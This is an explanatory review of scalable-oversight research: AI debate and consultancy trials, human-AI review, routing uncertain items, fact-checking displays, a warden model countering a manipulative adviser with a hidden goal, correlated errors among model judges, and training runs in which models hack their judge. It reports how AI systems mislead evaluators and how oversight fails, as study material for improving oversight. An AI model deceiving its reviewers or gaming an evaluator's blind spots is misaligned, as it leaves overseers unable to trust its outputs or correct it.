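When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated its quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

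Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled advisers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The results fit this, but they are weak evidence for it. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 12 points larger with human advisers than with GPT-4, with a standard error of about 8 points if the sessions were independent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with better AI debaters. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debaters again had a tool for quoting directly from the story. After several weeks of practice, human judges gave 953 verdicts in the final phase. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, compared with 40% when they had only the question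 and the two answers. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy.

The researchers then varied how persuasive the advisers were, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because selecting arguments helped the debater defending the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. With consultants, the judge became less accurate as persuasiveness increased. These results support the conclusion of Michael and colleagues, but only for a model judge and for arguments selected after they were written. They don't show whether the conclusion also holds for debaters trained to win.

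People who can read the stories without a time limit answer about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly. If we use that figure as expert accuracy, debate recovered (88 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 0.97 of the gap between unaided judges and experts. But Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which all the untimed readers had agreed, so expert accuracy was probably higher. If it was 100%, debate recovered 0.70 of the gap.

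In the same study, a language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so asking it directly would have been more accurate than having a person judge a debate. Debate is meant for systems whose direct answers people can't trust, so this result doesn't count against the method itself. But the trial simulated such a system by assigning false positions to a fairly honest model, which may lie less skilfully than one that had learned to deceive.

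Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Claims that judges already have opinions about

Judges in these trials had not read the science-fiction stories they were asked about, so they rarely had any view on them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical masks. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with skeptical ones. Each judge gave a verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. The debaters and consultants could cite reference sources.

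| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of this difference arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points over their first verdicts, about as much as it did for skeptical judges. For the skeptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

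The study also reports results separately for consultants who defended true and false positions, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the baseline. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant was right and 37% of those in which it was wrong. If q is the share of sessions with a correct consultant, consultancy matches the 70.1% that debate achieved when

84q + 37(1 − q) = 70.1

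which gives q ≈ 0.70. A single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have served these judges at least as well as a debate, provided that they responded to it in the same way. They might trust it more if they knew it was usually right, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

### The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on questions about ten scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. Two copies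 of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant read only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

The headline result is that debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

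| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

The best evidence for debate in this study is how people changed their answers. Debate changed the answers of 35% of people who started out wrong and 11% of those who started out right. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so people gave up correct answers about as readily as incorrect ones. If debate had only made people doubt themselves, its two figures should also have been similar.

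The size of the benefit is much less certain. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. If its members had replaced their first answers with coin tosses, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone is more than half of the reported gain. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. An accuracy of 57.6% is also close to chance for a choice between two answers. Someone who guessed on all 92 questions would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

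Two other groups read debates under the same conditions before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither increase was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The combined group started near chance, so its gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the first group's 16. Its final accuracy is also clearly above chance. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

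Accuracy improved the most among people who began with a false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but remained below chance. People ended up more confident than their accuracy justified. Average confidence rose from 58% to 68% with debate and from 57% to 73% with consultancy, although consultancy did not improve accuracy. High confidence after a debate was still some evidence of being right. In a larger sample that included some of the people who went on to discuss the debate, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

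Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their data do not rule out guessing. Participants read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same general topic, such as an accident involving a supersonic aircraft in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. A test of whether 58.4% is better than guessing gave a corrected p-value of 1.0.

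The paper argues for transfer partly because accuracy was nearly the same as in the ordinary debate condition. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the true effect on related questions could be much smaller. Transfer may still occur, because people who learn that supersonic airliners existed should find other questions about them easier. A larger trial would need to ask people who had not read the debate the same related questions.

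Some of the answers treated as correct may also be wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialists checked them. Some statements are debatable. For example, whether 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs depends on what counts as an organ. Errors in the answer key would lower the measured accuracy of well-informed judges.

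### Several judges instead of one

Combining judges' verdicts may help if individual judges are only slightly better than chance. Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes in proportion to confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

This is about what simple statistics would predict. Three independent judges who are each right with probability p reach a correct majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.586, the accuracy of the combined group after debate, that is 0.63. By the same reasoning, the majority of 101 such judges would be right about 96% of the time, but only if their mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because judges who share a false belief tend to make the same mistake. In panels where most members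 held a false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time, even after the debate.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Participants who talked in groups with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes were 63.0% accurate just before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it. In a mixed condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both conditions. On the evidence of this trial, a developer who wants more reliable verdicts would do better to collect them from each person separately.

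### Model judges

Trials with people are slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of human work. Using language models as judges allowed Carro and colleagues to add over 75,000 verdicts to their 507 human ones. A model can also judge the same debate twice, with the speakers' order reversed the second time, which removes a known bias toward one place in the order. Researchers can use weaker or stronger models as judges to study how the gap in ability between judge and debaters affects the result.

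In the trial by Khan and colleagues, model judges also could not see the stories. They showed the same pattern as people but were less accurate, answering correctly 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without advice. Results are much less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate had little advantage over direct answering when nothing was hidden from the judge, and could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. One possible reason is that models are trained to answer questions, and judging a debate is unfamiliar to them.

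Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of that model acts as a critic and decides whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Their version of consultancy has no critic, and the first model defends its own answer. Because the model is not required to argue for a false answer, this baseline is harder to beat than the usual one.

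Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and hardly changed it in the other two. Macro-F1 averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's catch rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points while its false-alarm rate stayed about the same.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked solutions less often after the critic gave its opinion, treating that opinion as evidence in itself. With only five pairs, other differences between the models could explain the pattern, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking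 also occurred in the same three pairs, so the study can't show which of them matters.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit, so this form of debate is hard to distinguish from CriticGPT's written critiques. Back-and-forth argument might still help in training by discouraging critics from making claims that someone can refute.

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same kind of debates that their human participants read, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate gave them little useful information and exposed them to a well-argued falsehood.

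To create judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate moved Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% for the true belief and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% for the false one, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. This may be weak evidence about belief, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. A model that gave more weight to the first instruction would appear resistant to changing its belief.

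Panels of models did not solve the problem either. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their joint accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The drop came mainly from panels in which two of the three held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. But these judges also had different demographic personas, so the gain may not be due to the mixture of models.

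A trial with model judges is direct evidence about a training process that will use such judges, but weak evidence about people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, anyone who had tested debate only on Sonnet 4 would have predicted that it harms human judges. Giving the model a human-like persona doesn't necessarily make it a better substitute. Rahman and colleagues designed model judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19, and these were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Their higher accuracy may make them useful judges, but they do not reproduce the human errors an experimenter would want to measure.

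### Why the results conflict

The human trials look contradictory if you compare only their conclusions. The last column of this table gives judges' accuracy without advice, taken either from a separate group of judgments or from the same judges' first answers. Where two figures appear, they are for the debate and consultancy groups.

| | What judges could see | Advisers | Debate | Consultancy | No advice |
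|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Story for 5 minutes, extracts | People | 72% | – | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 63%, 61% |
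| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% | 41%, 51% |

Hidden information probably explains much of the difference between the first row and the others. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story, so the arguments could add little. In the later QuALITY trials, the debaters were the judges' only source of evidence, and a good quotation could settle the question. Those trials may have measured how well debate reveals evidence more than how well it helps people evaluate evidence they already have. Carro and colleagues did not deliberately hide anything, but their participants knew little about the topics and had agreed not to look anything up, so the facts in the debate were new to most of them. Many of those facts were already in the model judges' training data.

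Debater skill could explain why AI debaters failed in 2023 and succeeded a year later on questions from the same collection. The newer debaters chose better quotations, and the newer consultants argued more convincingly for wrong answers, which lowered the baseline that debate was compared against. Even then, weak arguments for the correct answer were the most common cause of error in Khan and colleagues' debates. But the two teams also recruited and trained their judges differently, and nobody has tested one study's debaters with the other's judges.

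The baseline matters most for anyone deciding whether to use debate. In every trial with human judges where debate clearly beat consultancy, the consultant had to defend a false answer half the time. These trials show that an opponent protects judges from a dishonest adviser, but not that debate is better than a single critique or asking a good model for its honest opinion. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique did nearly as well as a full debate.

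An experimenter could separate these explanations by using the same questions and pool of judges throughout and changing one feature at a time. Only some judges would see the source material. The advisers would come from a weaker or a stronger model, and in an extra condition a single adviser would give its own best answer. With 200 verdicts per condition, a 10-point difference between two conditions would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so most groups would have to be larger than those in the trials so far.

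None of this would test obfuscated arguments, because a few sentences can settle most of the questions in these trials. To test them, the experimenter could take long proofs, plant an error in half of them, and tell the honest debater only that the conclusion does not follow. The opposing debater would defend the proof without knowing where the error was. If judges accepted the flawed proofs about as often as the sound ones, debate would have failed in the way that Barnes and Christiano described.

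## Which kinds of assistance make reviewers more accurate

Besides offering critiques and debates, an assistant can give reviewers its own verdict, explain its reasoning, state how confident it is, or just pass on the sources it found. Experimenters can compare these kinds of assistance by changing only what reviewers see. They can also change which items reviewers get, for example by giving them only the ones on which the model is unsure.

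### When a person and a model do better together

A person and a model show complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Assistance can help people a great deal without reaching this standard. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer. People classifying photos of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

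The two experiments fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
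| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 |

Reviewing an output usually means choosing among options, such as accept and reject, so it is one of the tasks where human-AI combinations did worse. The positive effect for creating content comes from only 34 comparisons and is not statistically significant, but the difference between creating content and choosing among options is significant. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference.

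These averages are a poor guide to any particular assistant, because results varied enormously between experiments and most of the AI systems are now old. The baseline is also slightly too high, since the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be high partly by luck. Still, that bias is too small to explain the gap between +0.46 and −0.54. The gap suggests that complementarity will become harder to achieve as models overtake people at more kinds of review.

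Participants in these experiments rarely had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis described telling participants the correct answers as they worked. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the average effect relative to the better of the human or the AI alone was −0.31. When they got both, it was +0.30, but this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues, who outperformed their assistant, saw the correct answer after every question. A developer could give reviewers the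 same kind of practice on tasks with known answers, but would then have to test whether they judge the assistant equally well on other tasks.

### Sending uncertain items to people

A person and a model can also work separately, with the model deciding the items it is confident about and the person deciding the rest. Suppose an AI is confident on 70% of items and right on 95% of those, but right on only 65% of the others. On its own, its accuracy is

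0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 65% = 86%

If a person who is 75% accurate on the uncertain items decides those instead, the total rises to

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 75% = 89%

A reviewer may be much less accurate than the AI overall, as long as she is more accurate than the AI on the items she receives and the AI's confidence can be used to identify those items.

The gain also requires her to make different mistakes from the AI. Out of 1,000 items, the AI has low confidence on 300 and is wrong on 105 of them. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she gets about 79 of those 105 right but gets wrong about 49 of the 195 that the AI got right. The net gain is 30 items, or 3 percentage points. If she instead makes every mistake the AI makes, she can't be more than 65% accurate on the 300 items, and overall accuracy can't exceed 86%.

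Routing does not correct the AI's confident mistakes, because no person reviews them. The example has 35 such mistakes, so even perfect review of the uncertain items would leave total accuracy at 96.5%.

### What fact-checkers should see

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested routing and nine kinds of assistance on the same task. Raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, described phosphorus and nitrogen as fertilizers for algae. The ground truth for each of the 1,918 sentences was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

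The assistant was a version of Gemini that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and did not choose them for skill in fact-checking. The raters could search the web themselves. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human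 majority. Using the human majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

They then tested whether assistance could help people with these uncertain sentences, even though the assistant was worse at them than people were. Ten groups of about 72 raters worked on the sentences. One group had no assistance, and each of the others saw a different display. The table shows individual accuracy for three of the groups. The last figure in the bottom row is approximate and is calculated from the other two.

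| What raters saw | All uncertain sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the AI's confidence score alongside its reasoning and verdicts did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw only the overall verdict and the confidence score also over-relied on the AI.

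Raters who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without verdicts, did somewhat worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, but these differences were not statistically significant. At least one was nearly as large as the significant effect of showing the verdict with a confidence score. The study is therefore weak evidence about which element reduces accuracy on these sentences, but much better evidence that the full display does.

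Search results and quotations were the only display that helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI may have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, and raters who never saw the conclusion had to draw their own. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but this is not corrected for the researchers' nine comparisons, one between each display and no assistance. With a strict correction, the improvement would not be statistically significant.

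Every kind of assistance made raters slower. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations took the longest but were right only 68.7% of the time, hardly more than unaided raters, so the quotations probably didn't help just by making raters spend more time. Showing raters two opposing AI explanations, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%. Raters may have ignored these explanations, which were very long and came from a model that wasn't trained to argue both sides.

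Paying raters more for accuracy did not stop over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered further groups of raters double their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the full display without the confidence score still followed the AI's wrong verdicts. Quotations no longer made a statistically significant difference when raters were offered the bonus.

### How practice changed the result

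To get enough verdicts for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the trial with quotations and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The AI alone scored 3.6 points lower, and sending the uncertain sentences to unaided people scored 2 points lower.

The 2-point difference may come more from practice than from the quotations, because the unaided verdicts came from the first round of the study. In a later round, when unaided and assisted raters worked over the same period, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals with quotations in the repeated trial. Overall accuracy was now 90.3% with routing to the majority of unaided raters and 90.5% with routing to those with quotations. The full display with confidence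 scores lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Routing is the best-supported improvement in the study, since it beat the AI alone in every round where the researchers tested it. Quotations probably help inexperienced raters and seem harmless for experienced ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting assistance as raters improve. Most studies of assistance run a single trial with new recruits, which would not have revealed this need.

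Better assistance could not have raised the total much further, because about three quarters of the remaining errors in the 91.3% system were verdicts that the AI was confident about and no person had checked.

### Warnings about another adviser

An assistant can also comment on someone else's advice rather than on the question itself. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions in conversation with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board and which files to let a coding agent access. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. In half of the experimental conditions, a second model, called a warden, read the conversation and could send the participant warnings that the adviser did not see.

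The manipulative adviser succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, and 19 points in the hiring scenario, where it was not statistically significant. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser, so the result is some evidence that a weaker system can help people resist manipulation by a stronger one.

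But when the adviser was honest, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. In the hiring scenario, the warden flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. In the investment scenario, its warnings reinforced the fears of people who were already too worried about the worst case. If the warnings had only made people suspicious of any adviser, this loss and the gain with a manipulative adviser should have been closer in size.

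Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a share m of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents bad decisions in 35.0m percent of conversations and causes them in 8.6(1 − m) percent. If fewer than about one conversation in five were manipulative, the warden would cause more bad decisions than it prevented, although it could still be worthwhile if the decisions it prevented were more harmful than those it caused. Some false alarms did little damage. In the file scenario, for example, people usually offered the honest agent a few specific files instead of refusing altogether.

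Wachowiak and colleagues show that a specific warning can improve people's decisions, as a critique can, when the main danger is a persuasive adviser. Their study can't show complementarity because they did not have the warden make the four decisions itself.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Because human reviewers are slow and expensive, developers often replace them with a second model or a panel of models. This has the same weakness as the routing example, because another judge adds little if it is wrong on the same items. Two judges have correlated errors when they make the same mistakes more often than you would expect from their accuracies alone.

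Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of this for multiple-choice questions. It works like the agreement beyond chance between conference committees, except that two models agree only if they choose the same answer. On questions with n options, two unrelated models with accuracies a and b would do so with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

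The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to pick the same wrong option. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

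The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

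Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing a judge other than the model under review. The problem may also get worse as models improve, because Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study does not establish that similarity causes the biased scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

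Correlated errors can remove nearly all the benefit of a vote. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and took several votes from the same model. The correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for those from MiniMax, another developer. A statistical model that takes this correlation into account predicted the accuracy of the panels to within 2 percentage points. Applied to a judge that is right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, it gives the following:

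| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judge | 80.0% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 89.6% |
| Majority of three, correlation of 0.7 | 80.5% |

The paper's own example is less clear. Accuracy with the smallest Qwen3 judge rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But a judge that is right less than half the time would have done worse with more independent votes, so correlation did not prevent a gain here. High correlation is also unsurprising when all the votes come from one model. It is more informative that panels of different models also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would have produced.

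Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for a judge that differs enough from language models to help. They tested two decision models, which read a text and return the probability of each permitted verdict without writing out any reasoning. They compared these with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated. On the 84 graded-scale mistakes about which the first decision model, Jev, was most confident, the language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

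Some of these may not be real mistakes. The human raters had disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors that several people had rated, and the models may not have known the conventions the raters followed. When a decision model kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to one of the three language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. The main benefit was saving money, since this often cost less than half as much as using the best language model. Panels of judges did no better than their most accurate member.

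People seem to be more useful as a second opinion, at least on some tasks. In the fact-checking study, unaided raters were right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong. With quotations, taking the raters' majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%, close to the roughly 90% that five independent raters would reach. Jain and colleagues did not test a second model on the same sentences, so we don't know how much of this advantage is specific to people.

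How the AI's help is displayed can reduce that advantage, because people who rely on the AI too much make errors similar to its own. Unaided fact-checkers were about 10 points less accurate on sentences the AI got wrong than on those it got right. The difference was 15 points when they saw quotations and about 40 when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Reviewers who have all read the same wrong verdict are likely to make the same mistake, so adding more of them would correct fewer errors.

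## Tests in which a system is trained against the evaluator

Blind spots that reviewers share become a bigger problem when a developer trains a system on their verdicts, because the training rewards every flaw they miss. Experiments with a fixed set of outputs can't show how much bigger, since training changes which flaws the system produces.

### How to test an evaluator by training against it

The experimenter needs a task with cheap ground truth, such as mathematics problems with an answer key, and sets some problems aside for testing. The test has four steps:

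1. Train a system to win the evaluator's approval, without using the answer key.
2. At regular intervals, have the system answer the test problems. Record the share of answers the evaluator approves and the share that are correct.
3. Repeat the training with the same evaluator but no assistance, to see what the assistance adds.
4. Repeat it with the answer key as the reward, to see how much the system could have learned from perfect verdicts.

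If approval rises while correctness stalls or falls, the system is hacking the evaluator. The approval rate alone can't show this, because it also rises when answers improve. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the evaluator rejects 80% of the wrong answers (her catch rate) and 10% of the correct ones (her false-alarm rate). She approves 62 answers, of which 54 are correct and 8 are wrong. After training, she approves 90. This could mean that all 100 answers are now correct and her two rates haven't changed. It could also mean that still only 60 are correct, and she approves 57 of those and 33 of the 40 wrong ones, so her catch rate has fallen to 17.5%.

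The gap between approval and correctness can miss another kind of failure. A critic that persuades the evaluator to reject correct answers lowers her approval but makes her verdicts worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of mistake:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

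TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers the judge approves, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers it rejects. A coefficient of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.71 to 0.20.

The ground truth should come from something the system can't influence, and a stronger model may not qualify. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) cites *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used a second model as the ground truth. Systems trained with a reasoning judge scored well with this second model, partly because their outputs exploited it.

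### Human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this problem in human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). According to Wang's summary, training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. The study is evidence that human evaluators face the problem, but it does not show whether assistance would solve it.

Having people supply every verdict during training would take a great deal of work. Even a small run in Wang's study used 64 answers per step for at least 150 steps, which is at least 9,600 answers. At five minutes per verdict, people would need at least 800 hours to judge them, and the study had more than 40 runs. Developers who use RLHF avoid this work by using a reward model in place of the raters during training. Researchers can still ask people to judge outputs from before and after training.

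Another approach is to train a system to give answers that are easier to check, as Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did with prover-verifier games. Elasky and colleagues describe the method as repeatedly training a "prover" to write solutions that a small verifier model can evaluate, and note that its aim is clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. Clearer reasoning should help people find mistakes, but an answer can be easy to follow and still be wrong, so this method needs the same comparison with ground truth.

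The training tests of 2026 used language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

### What happens without assistance

Wang trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Another language model judged each solution. It saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied only yes or no. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, which should have made oversight relatively easy.

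The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter model's results on 200 test problems before training and after 150 steps. Initial ranking accuracy is the probability that the judge, before training, scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge (parameters) | Initial ranking accuracy | Answers approved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
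| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

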